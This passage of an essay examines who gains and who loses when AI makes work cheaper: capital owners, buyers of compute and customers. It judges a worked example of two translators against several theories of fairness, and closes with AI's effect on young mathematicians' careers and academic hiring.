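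The economists Seth Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson argue, as Khurana (2020) explains in *Research summary*, that digital technology makes ordinary labour and capital plentiful, so a growing share of income goes to a third factor that stays scarce, which they call "genius". In their model, training more middle-skilled workers lowers those workers' wages, because more of them compete for the same jobs, while a larger supply of genius raises ordinary wages. If AI could supply genius, the model implies that top pay would fall and ordinary workers would gain. But their "genius" also includes patents, dominant platforms and well-run organisations, which belong to firms. The owners of those firms could keep collecting rent after star researchers had lost theirs.

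### People who own shares and AI models

The economist Branko Milanović coined the word "homoploutia" for being rich in both wages and capital. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), his essay with Nils Gilman, counts people as homoploutic if they are in the top tenth of the population for labour income, capital income and total income. About 3% of Americans qualify, and the share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1%, because well-paid doctors and lawyers there seldom own enough property to qualify.

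*La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), an Italian translation of the essay, explains that having both a salary and investments protects people because they still have a salary if the stock market has a bad year, and investments if they lose their job. The American homoploutic class receives about $20,500 per person from capital each year, or $82,000 for a family of four. About 60% of American households have almost no capital income.

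Milanović and Gilman go too far in thinking this combination makes people invulnerable. If AI cuts a lawyer's salary from $300,000 to $200,000, her family's capital income would have to rise from $82,000 to $182,000 to make up the loss. Their investments would make the loss easier to bear but wouldn't cancel it. Shares in companies that profit from AI would protect her better than shares in general, because they should rise when AI cuts her salary.

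In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanovic imagines a society of four classes. The lowest class has no work and lives on state benefits. Above it are service workers whom AI can't yet replace, then people rich in both wages and capital, and finally a small number of extremely rich owners. He thinks the third class may grow, since its members can use their high salaries to buy shares in the most profitable companies. But they can do this only if those salaries last long enough, and graduates who never get a first well-paid job won't have a high salary to invest.

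The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, accepts that AI may narrow pay gaps between workers but thinks total inequality could still rise. When AI takes over a worker's task, some of the income from that task moves from wages to capital. Leigh cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and the gains go mostly to households that already own more. He adds that factories used to buy their own machines, whereas many businesses now get AI as a service from a few companies, and these companies could become like toll roads for the whole economy. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, similarly argues that AI is becoming an asset that earns rent for its owners and changes what graduates' skills are worth.

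Fortune (2026) reports that the top fifth of American earners hold 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households own directly, while the shares of the bottom two-fifths are worth about one year of their wages. Morgan Stanley strategists expected AI companies to supply nearly 40% of earnings growth at large American firms in 2026 and 2027. *The New Inequality* (Krugman, 2026) describes a shift in what drives inequality, from education to the ownership of capital. Wages are falling as a share of American national income and profits are rising, but we can't tell from these totals how much of the change is due to AI.

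Owners could also lose. Milanovic points out that companies may invest so much in AI that the profit on each dollar falls, and that AI may make older equipment and businesses worthless. Competition is the bigger threat to owners who charge for access to AI. If several companies sell equally good models, or publish models that anyone can download, none of them can charge the $1,700 a contract that a single owner could. The gains would also spread if more people owned shares, for example through pension funds.

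### People who can buy more computing

AI models give better answers when they use more computing, so people with more money may be able to buy more intelligence. Liu (2026) reports in *Will AI erase all meritocracy?* that mathematicians began to worry about this after OpenAI published 700 mathematics papers at once. The argument is that talented people without money could once rise through hard intellectual work, but if intelligence depends on how much computing someone can pay for, people who aren't already rich will have no way up.

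This argument is partly right. Jaffe and Sherburn let an earlier Claude model think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53%. The model then seemed 1.38 times as efficient, though the difference could be due to chance. By their estimate of the trend, ordinary progress would produce a gain of that size in only about 1.4 months.

Prices also fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies by task, and in 2025 Epoch AI put it anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, an analysis that costs $1,000 today would cost about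 $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

On that trend, someone with a hundred times as much money as a rival can afford the same result about 1.8 years earlier. How much that matters depends on the work. A tenant who wants her lease checked only needs a good enough answer, and she loses nothing if a millionaire gets a more elaborate one. But a mathematician gets little credit for proving a theorem 1.8 years after somebody else. Being ahead also matters in a lawsuit, because each side is trying to beat the other, so a richer client can keep an advantage however cheap AI becomes.

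Falling prices should therefore give poor people access to AI, but may still always leave them behind in contests. The trend could also slow down, and it doesn't apply to models that companies keep for themselves. But even before AI, talented people needed money to compete. Markovits estimates that rich American families invest $10 million in a child's education, which suggests how unequal the old contest was.

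### Customers

History suggests that customers usually get most of the benefit from new technology. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to customers through lower prices, as rivals copied the innovations and competed. Early evidence suggests that the same is true of AI. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported an experiment that offered Americans money to go without AI tools for a month. They estimated from the answers that the tools had been worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, while the main suppliers earned about $7 billion from them.

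These figures measure what users would accept in payment, which is less reliable than a fall in the price of something they used to buy. But the students who raised their exam scores with the free version of ChatGPT are customers who gained without paying.

Customers don't all gain equally. A small business that orders 20 contracts a year would save $34,000 if the price per contract fell from $2,000 to $300, while a cleaner who has never hired a lawyer would save nothing. She might gain more from advice that used to be too expensive, such as help challenging an eviction. But most of her income goes on housing and food, and AI hasn't made either much cheaper.

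The law could also keep prices high. If only lawyers may draft contracts, paralegals can't compete with them, and lawyers who use AI can keep charging $2,000 for much less work. Lawyers would then collect more rent than before AI, even though their ability had become less scarce. Removing the restriction would lower fees, but clients would need a way to tell a sound contract from one that only looks sound. Otherwise they may keep paying for a well-known firm's name.

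Many customers are also workers, but the customers who gain from AI may live in different countries from the workers who lose. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines, which earn much of their income by selling services abroad. An American software company that replaces a call centre in Manila with AI may pass the saving on to its customers, but the call centre's workers lose their wages and probably don't buy the software.

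## Judging AI's effects on careers by each theory of fairness

When AI makes work cheaper, the people who save money are often not the people whose pay falls, so whether the change is fair depends on how much each group's gains and losses matter. Suppose Ada and Ben translate long documents for the same firm and work the same hours. Ada translates 100 a year and Ben 60. Clients pay $1,000 for each document and the firm passes the money on to the translator, so Ada earns $100,000 and Ben $60,000. With an AI tool that costs almost nothing, Ada could translate 110 a year and Ben 100. Their pay would then depend on how the clients and the firm respond.

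| | Ada earns | Ben earns | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | $100,000 | $60,000 | |
| **Case A: the price holds** | $110,000 | $100,000 | Clients buy 50 more translations at the old price |
| **Case B: the price falls by 40%** | $66,000 | $60,000 | Clients pay $64,000 less for the 160 translations they bought before |
| **Case C: the firm keeps only Ada** | $100,000 | Nothing | The firm keeps $60,000, less the cost of the AI |

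In case C, the firm buys a more powerful system that lets Ada do all 160 translations herself. The table below gives the verdict on each of the three cases under each theory of fairness, and its last column gives a fact that would change at least one of the verdicts.

| Theory | Case A | Case B | Case C | A fact that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Desert by effort** | Fairer than before | As fair as A | Unfair if Ben wants to work | Ada studied for years to become faster |
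| **Desert by contribution** | Fair | Fair if the market price measures contribution | Unclear | What Ben could do with the same AI |
| **Luck egalitarianism** | Better | Smaller gap, but Ben gains nothing | Worse | Ben turned down training that would have saved his job |
| **Difference principle** | Good if Ben is among the worst-off | Good if the clients are | Bad unless someone helps Ben | Ben finds other work |
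| **Equal standing** | No objection | No objection | Bad if Ben can't live as an equal | Ben has useful unpaid work and a secure income |
| **Libertarian entitlement** | Just | Just | Just | The firm broke a contract |

### If both translators keep their jobs

Someone who thinks people deserve pay according to their effort should object to the pay before AI, when Ada earned 67% more than Ben for the same hours. In cases A and B she earns only 10% more, so the two cases are equally fair by this standard. Ben earns $40,000 more in A than in B, but the standard depends only on relative pay.

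Counting Ada's training could change that verdict. Suppose each of them works 2,000 hours a year for 30 years, and Ada first spent 6,000 unpaid hours studying in the evenings. Her total is then 66,000 hours to Ben's 60,000, so she deserves 10% more, which is what she gets with AI. If she had studied for 20,000 hours, she would deserve a third more than Ben, and her pay with AI would be too low.

By Mankiw's measure of contribution, pay is fair in both cases because each translator receives the market value of their work. In case B, though, Ada translates ten more documents than before but earns $34,000 less because people like Ben can now do nearly as much. Anyone who measures contribution by its usefulness will think she deserves at least her old pay.

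Ben's 40 extra translations required both him and the tool, so it is also hard to say whose contribution they are. The people who set lower pay for AI users in experiments would probably pay him less than the market does.

If Ada is faster because of talent, a luck egalitarian will welcome case A, since an unfair gap shrinks and nobody loses. Case B shrinks the gap further, from $40,000 to $6,000, but only by taking money from Ada. If we consider only the two translators, that is levelling down. But the clients save almost twice what Ada loses, so the argument for B depends on who they are. If they are refugees who need documents for a court hearing, many of them are worse off than Ada through bad luck, and their gain matters more than her loss. If they are shipping companies, the savings may go to shareholders.

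Under Rawls's difference principle, the judgement also depends on how the clients fare, because Ben, on $60,000, is probably not among the worst-off. A cleaner on $30,000 gains nothing from case A unless Ada and Ben's higher taxes pay for something she uses. Case B helps her if she buys translations or things that translations make cheaper. The principle could therefore favour B over A even though both translators would prefer A.

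Anderson's theory of equal standing gives little reason to object to either case, because both translators earn enough to live as equals. Nozick would accept both cases, because clients may pay whatever price the translators agree to.

### If the firm keeps only Ada

Nozick would also accept case C, provided the firm honoured Ben's contract. But suppose the firm trained its AI on Ben's old translations, as the software company trained its customer-support tool on its agents' chats. If Ben's contract allowed this, he has no claim. If he was a freelancer who had kept the copyright, the firm took something of his, and Nozick's theory requires it to put that right.

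Desert by effort has a strange result in case C. Ben does no work, so he deserves no pay, even though he would gladly work as many hours as Ada. The theory covers only how to divide pay among workers, not who should get the chance to work. Someone who admires effort will probably think that Ben has lost something he deserved, but they need a further principle to explain what.

For a luck egalitarian, case C is the worst of the three. The gap is now $100,000, and Ben lost his job because a machine improved, which he didn't choose. A luck egalitarian would object less if Ben had refused paid training from the firm that would have saved his job. Even then, he would have been gambling on how fast AI would improve, which few people could have predicted.

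Under the difference principle, the main question is whether anyone can make up Ben's loss. Suppose the AI costs $10,000. The firm gains $50,000 and Ben loses $60,000, so even if the government transferred the firm's whole gain to Ben, he would still be $10,000 short. The firm profits from replacing him only because it doesn't bear his loss. In case B, the clients could make up Ada's $34,000 loss and still be $30,000 better off.

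Case C looks better if Ben finds other work. If he earns $25,000 in a new job, he needs another $35,000 to match his old income, and the firm could pay him that and keep $15,000. In this example, total income rises whenever Ben's new job pays more than the AI costs. The evidence on graduates who miss out on good first jobs suggests that many people in his position will find worse-paid work. Their new income makes compensation affordable, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay it.

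Rawls would judge the rules of the economy rather than individual dismissals. A rule that stopped firms from replacing workers with AI would also stop prices from falling for poor clients. He would ask whether the worst-off do better over their whole lives in a society that allows this and taxes the gains than in one that forbids it.

Anderson would ask whether Ben can still live as an equal. He can't if he has to convince an official every fortnight that he is unemployable, even if the benefit is generous. Whether money is enough also depends on how much it matters to contribute to society. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that theories of justice will judge technological unemployment differently depending on how much they value this contribution, which they tie to work in a sense broader than paid employment. Ben might contribute by looking after his father. They add that machines are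 less likely to take over care work, so egalitarians should want people to share its burdens equally. Otherwise the people who lose their jobs, or the women in their families, might end up doing most of it.

Ada's position is weaker than her unchanged salary suggests. Suppose Ben could do 145 translations with the same AI and would still accept $60,000. Before paying for the AI, the firm would make $85,000 from employing him and only $60,000 from employing Ada. She would have to accept $75,000 to be as profitable as he is. If their skills with AI are that close, the firm will stop paying her $100,000 once it notices that Ben would be more profitable.

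### Who should get the remaining job

Most people would say that Ada should keep the job because she was the better translator. Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, distinguishes two ideas of merit that could support this answer. Retrospective merit treats a position as a reward for someone's achievements or existing qualities. Prospective merit is the contribution a person would make to some stated goal in that position. Retrospective merit is enough to decide who gets the title of world chess champion, but not who gets a job, because how well someone does the job will affect the firm and its clients.

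On the prospective view, who has more merit depends on the goal. Durlauf illustrates this with a stronger and a weaker student, and a better and a worse college. A planner who wants to produce the most outstanding graduate will send the stronger student to the better college, while one who wants to do the most for the weaker student will send that student there instead. If the goal is the highest total skill, the place at the better college should go to whichever student gains more from it, which could be either.

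AI can change the answer to the last kind of question. Suppose whichever translator leaves the firm will become a teacher, and Ada's teaching would be worth $70,000 a year and Ben's $40,000.

| | Ada translates, Ben teaches | Ben translates, Ada teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | $100,000 + $40,000 = $140,000 | $60,000 + $70,000 = $130,000 |
| **With AI** | $160,000 + $40,000 = $200,000 | $145,000 + $70,000 = $215,000 |

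Without AI, Ada is $40,000 better than Ben at translating and $30,000 better at teaching, so she should translate. AI narrows her advantage in translation to $15,000, so she now does more good by teaching while Ben translates. She is still better at both jobs, and would get the translation job under retrospective merit. Someone who cares most about the worse-off of the two would choose Ben for it, since he has more to lose.

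Ada might reply that she deserves the job because she would do it better. Durlauf notes that David Miller defends claims to jobs in this way. The argument is about future performance, even though it uses the word "desert". It supports Ada if the firm considers only its own translations. It doesn't show that she deserves the job when her leaving would benefit more people, though a firm has little reason to count those benefits.

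Prospective merit also requires much more information. The firm knows how well each translator worked last year, but it needs to know how well they will work with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found only a moderate link between the two. Even in education, where researchers have studied the question for decades, Durlauf reports little evidence on whether strong students gain more than weak ones from better colleges. He thinks it is too pessimistic to conclude that employers should fall back on rewarding past achievement, much as Hayek preferred fixed principles to guesses about consequences. In Durlauf's view, people can still make choices that turn out reasonably well across a range of assumptions. The firm could, for instance, let both translators use the system for a month before choosing.

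Durlauf also shows that choosing the best match at every stage of schooling can lead to a worse result by the end, because weaker students fall so far behind early on that later teaching does less for them. He suggests that mixing students early and separating them later may work better. Hiring has a similar problem, because firms that always hire whoever would do the job best this year never train beginners.

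### What people who trained under the old rules are owed

Ada may say that she chose translation because it paid well, and that society let her down by changing the terms. Philosophers call an expectation legitimate if a person is entitled to rely on it, but they disagree about when that is so. Persad (2017) argues in *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice* that a society following Rawls's principles would guarantee her the same basic liberties, fair opportunity and decent minimum as everyone else, but no particular salary. One of Persad's examples is a truck driver replaced by self-driving vehicles.

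Persad builds on Rawls's discussion of free trade. Removing tariffs may hurt workers in an industry, but Rawls thinks the change is justified if it benefits the least advantaged. He doesn't want to leave free trade unchecked, but he thinks measures to soften it should be chosen from a general point of view, not one industry's. Treating the truck driver as special would also be hard to explain to a cleaner who never had a good salary to lose.

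Others give expectations more weight. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that a government introducing national health insurance should respect doctors' legitimate expectations of the pay they could have earned before. Aaron James thinks it seems unfair to make one person $1,000 poorer just to make someone else $1,500 richer. Case B is similar, since Ada loses $34,000 and the clients save $64,000. His objection is strong if the clients are shipping companies. It is weak if they are refugees, because their need is a better reason for the change than the fact that they gain more than Ada loses.

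Persad also argues that democratic change gives people fair warning. A legislature has to debate a petrol tax before imposing it, so homeowners can object or prepare. This is less reassuring about AI, because companies decide when to release it and no legislature voted on whether translators should lose their income. Persad could reply that governments choose not to stop those companies, and that he sees no decisive reason to treat losses from technology differently from losses caused by laws, but neither point gives translators the warning that a legislative debate would have given them.

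*Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment* (2017) points out that, on Rawls's view, public rules entitle people to what they were promised only if the rules belong to a fully just system, and that probably no country has one. So Ada can't appeal to the old rules as just. But Persad's answer to her assumes that everyone has fair opportunities and a decent minimum, and she can't fall back on these in a country that doesn't provide them. In such a country, some special help may be better than none, although fixing the general system would be fairer.

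Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, propose a narrower test for people who lose out as countries cut carbon emissions. A broken expectation may justify special treatment if it undermines a person's ability to plan, infringes basic moral rights or is extremely burdensome. They also think governments should warn people early enough to change their plans. By this test, Ada probably isn't entitled to help for losing $34,000 a year while she still earns $66,000, but Ben may well be in case C, where he loses his whole income. A coal miner can find out when the mine will close, but nobody could have told Ben when AI would translate as well as he does.

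Public bodies may owe more when they have encouraged people to rely on them. According to UEA's *Should governmental administrative agencies be forced by the courts to do what they said they were going to do?*, the philosopher Alexander Brown argues that an agency that creates an expectation and then frustrates it should compensate people for the losses it directly causes. If a ministry had advertised translation to students as a safe career, Ben could blame it for his choice of training. But the ministry didn't build the AI, so it would be hard to say that it also frustrated the expectation it created.

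Compensation could cover either the income Ada expected or her wasted training. If she expected 20 more years at her old salary, she loses $680,000 in case B. If her 6,000 hours of study were worth $20 an hour, her training cost $120,000. If that study was the reason she earned $40,000 a year more than Ben, she recovered its cost in three years, so after ten years in the job she has no claim for wasted training. Somebody who finished the same course last week has recovered nothing. The largest payments would therefore go to established high earners if compensation covered lost income, and to beginners if it covered wasted training. Beginners also have the best case under luck egalitarianism.

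Parr (2022) asks what insurance people would reasonably want against the risk that machines will replace them. He concludes that governments owe displaced workers retraining, policies that create new jobs, and unemployment benefits. Somebody who didn't know whether she would be Ada or Ben would probably want a way back to work as well as money. But if Amodei is right that AI will soon be good at whatever people retrain for, retraining would be less useful, and she would spend more of her premium on a secure income.

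### Mathematics

Research mathematicians already face much of what Ada and Ben face. By autumn 2026, AI models were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude in about six weeks. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which mathematicians were still trying to put into a form people could understand.

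In October, three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics, while 9% said more likely. 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

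The participants were also pessimistic about jobs. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of them thought AI would make it harder to get a post that could lead to tenure (a permanent position), and 6.9% thought it would make it easier. The participants volunteered, so worried people may be overrepresented. They were also describing how their plans had changed during a few dramatic months, and some will probably change them back. But the gap between the two figures is so large that most of the young mathematicians who took part surely did feel discouraged.

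Theorems have no market price in academic mathematics. Universities pay people, and candidates compete for a fairly fixed number of permanent posts, mainly by proving things first. If 100 people compete for ten posts and AI lets each write three times as many papers, there are still ten posts, so each paper does less to get its author hired. This resembles case B, with the users of mathematics in place of the clients.

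One respondent described something closer to case C. A university manager could spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc or, for the same money, give 20 professors $2,000 worth of AI each. An established professor is in Ada's place and the postdoc in Ben's, though the professor keeps the job because of tenure and may be no better than the postdoc at working with AI.

Whether the manager's choice is right depends on what mathematics is for. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that if the only goal is to produce mathematical truth, society should divide its mathematics budget among people and machines according to how much truth each can produce. In that case, the $2,000 worth of AI may have more merit than the postdoc on Durlauf's prospective definition. But Aougab holds that mathematics is by definition something humans do. On that view, the goal is for people to understand mathematics,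 and a machine can help with that but can't do it for them.

A good answer has to say why the public should pay for human understanding. One reason is that somebody must decide which results to rely on and explain them to engineers and students. This would justify paying some mathematicians, though perhaps fewer than now. More than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave if mathematicians mostly digested and explained machine proofs. DeepTech reports that some also thought AI might soon do the explaining.

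Some mathematicians see an opportunity in these changes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), an anonymous mathematician in the United States compares two graduate students. One joins a well-funded group in a fashionable area, with a famous adviser and visitors who can suggest problems or explain a technique. The other works on a respectable but neglected problem, with hardly anyone to ask. Both may understand their subjects well, but the first student finishes with more papers and more people to recommend her, and hiring committees treat this as a difference in merit.

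The writer thinks AI could give the second student some of the help that used to depend on being in the right department. It can explain a paper, fill in background and answer elementary questions at any hour without making her feel stupid. This claim is stronger than Altman's about art because the student, like the poor children in Williams's warrior society, lacks a chance and not just a skill.

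The essay admits that committees might respond by relying more on pedigree, that rich groups could buy more powerful AI, and that departments could demand more papers. DeepTech's account of the survey supports the worry about money. More than 60% of the respondents who used AI for research paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since said it will widen free access to up to 200,000 academic researchers, which would help.

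AI may also narrow the gap by making things worse for the luckier student. Some respondents said their advisers often answered questions by telling them to ask AI. Others had stopped discussing unfinished work. One group had shared a problem with a visitor and agreed to solve it together without AI, but a few days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. If people share ideas only with close colleagues, outsiders like the neglected student could end up worse off overall, even with AI's help.

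Even if AI gives both students an equal chance, it doesn't create more jobs. If 50 more people can now write an excellent thesis, 150 compete for the ten jobs, and the average candidate's chance falls from 10% to under 7%. Supporters of substantive equality of opportunity would call this fairer. Anderson and Gheaus might ask why so many able people must risk their twenties competing for so few jobs.

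AI's effects on careers will depend largely on how departments hire. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until the end of August 2026, the main test for jobs and promotion was still who had proved a theorem first. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose relying more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and less on papers alone. In Durlauf's terms, this would shift hiring from rewarding past results towards judging what a person will add to a department.

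*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models why such a reform is hard to start. Applicants choose whether to study their field deeply or to study it superficially and let AI produce papers. Departments see only how many papers an applicant has and whether she passed a test of understanding, such as an interview. If papers alone are enough to get a job, nobody studies deeply, however good the test is, because applicants can be hired without passing it.

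Suppose papers alone aren't enough and 90% of people who don't understand their field fail the test. Deep study then raises the chance of passing from 10% to 100%. If a job is worth 100 to a student and avoiding the extra study is worth 20, studying deeply leaves her 70 better off on average, as long as departments hire people who pass. But if everybody has studied superficially, anyone who passes was lucky, so departments won't hire people for passing, and a student who studies deeply gains nothing. One department can't fix this alone, because students won't change their plans for a single employer. Pal and Park conclude that departments need to commit together, and in advance, to rewarding understanding.

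In their model, some able students can study deeply or publish a lot, but not both. In one numerical example, 98% of those hired understand their field if departments also take people with few papers who pass the test, compared with 86% if departments insist on many papers. The student with the neglected problem would gain from the more open rule.

In the model, the test is fair to everyone, but interviews often are not, as Karabel's research on college admissions showed. In a discussion at the blackboard, a committee could unintentionally favour insiders by mistaking the confidence of a student from a famous group for understanding. Asking every candidate the same questions, and hiding where each one studied until the committee has scored the answers, would reduce the risk.

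Pal and Park also assume that people who use AI to write papers learn nothing from it, while the anonymous mathematician expects students to learn a lot. If Pal and Park are right, AI mostly lets people look better than they are, and departments should discount papers heavily. If the mathematician is right, the neglected student may catch up, and a good interview would show it. The Texas students who taught themselves with ChatGPT scored higher on their exam than those without it. This slightly favours the mathematician's view, but they studied for only three days, which is very different from doing a doctorate.

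Young mathematicians also trained under the old rules. Universities never promised them permanent posts, which were scarce long before AI, so they have a weak claim to the careers they hoped for but a better claim to fair treatment while the rules change. A student who spent five years on one hard problem because committees valued that shouldn't lose a job to someone who produced twenty papers with AI in a summer. Departments could give more weight to work that candidates did before 2026, or ask them to explain their results in person.

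Departments mainly owe prospective students a warning. More than half of the respondents rated their department's handling of AI poorly, and most departments had no clear rules on how much AI people may use in a paper or how committees should judge the result. A department that keeps admitting students without telling them how it will assess them is harder to defend than one that shrinks its programme and says why.

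In October the Simons Foundation, a private American funder of science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops, checks on AI-assisted results and new professional standards. DeepTech quotes a mathematician who estimated that the money would fund only a few dozen two-year postdocs and noted that most of it would go towards checking AI's output. In November the German Mathematical Society called on the whole profession to improve conditions for young researchers, who face the hardest competition.
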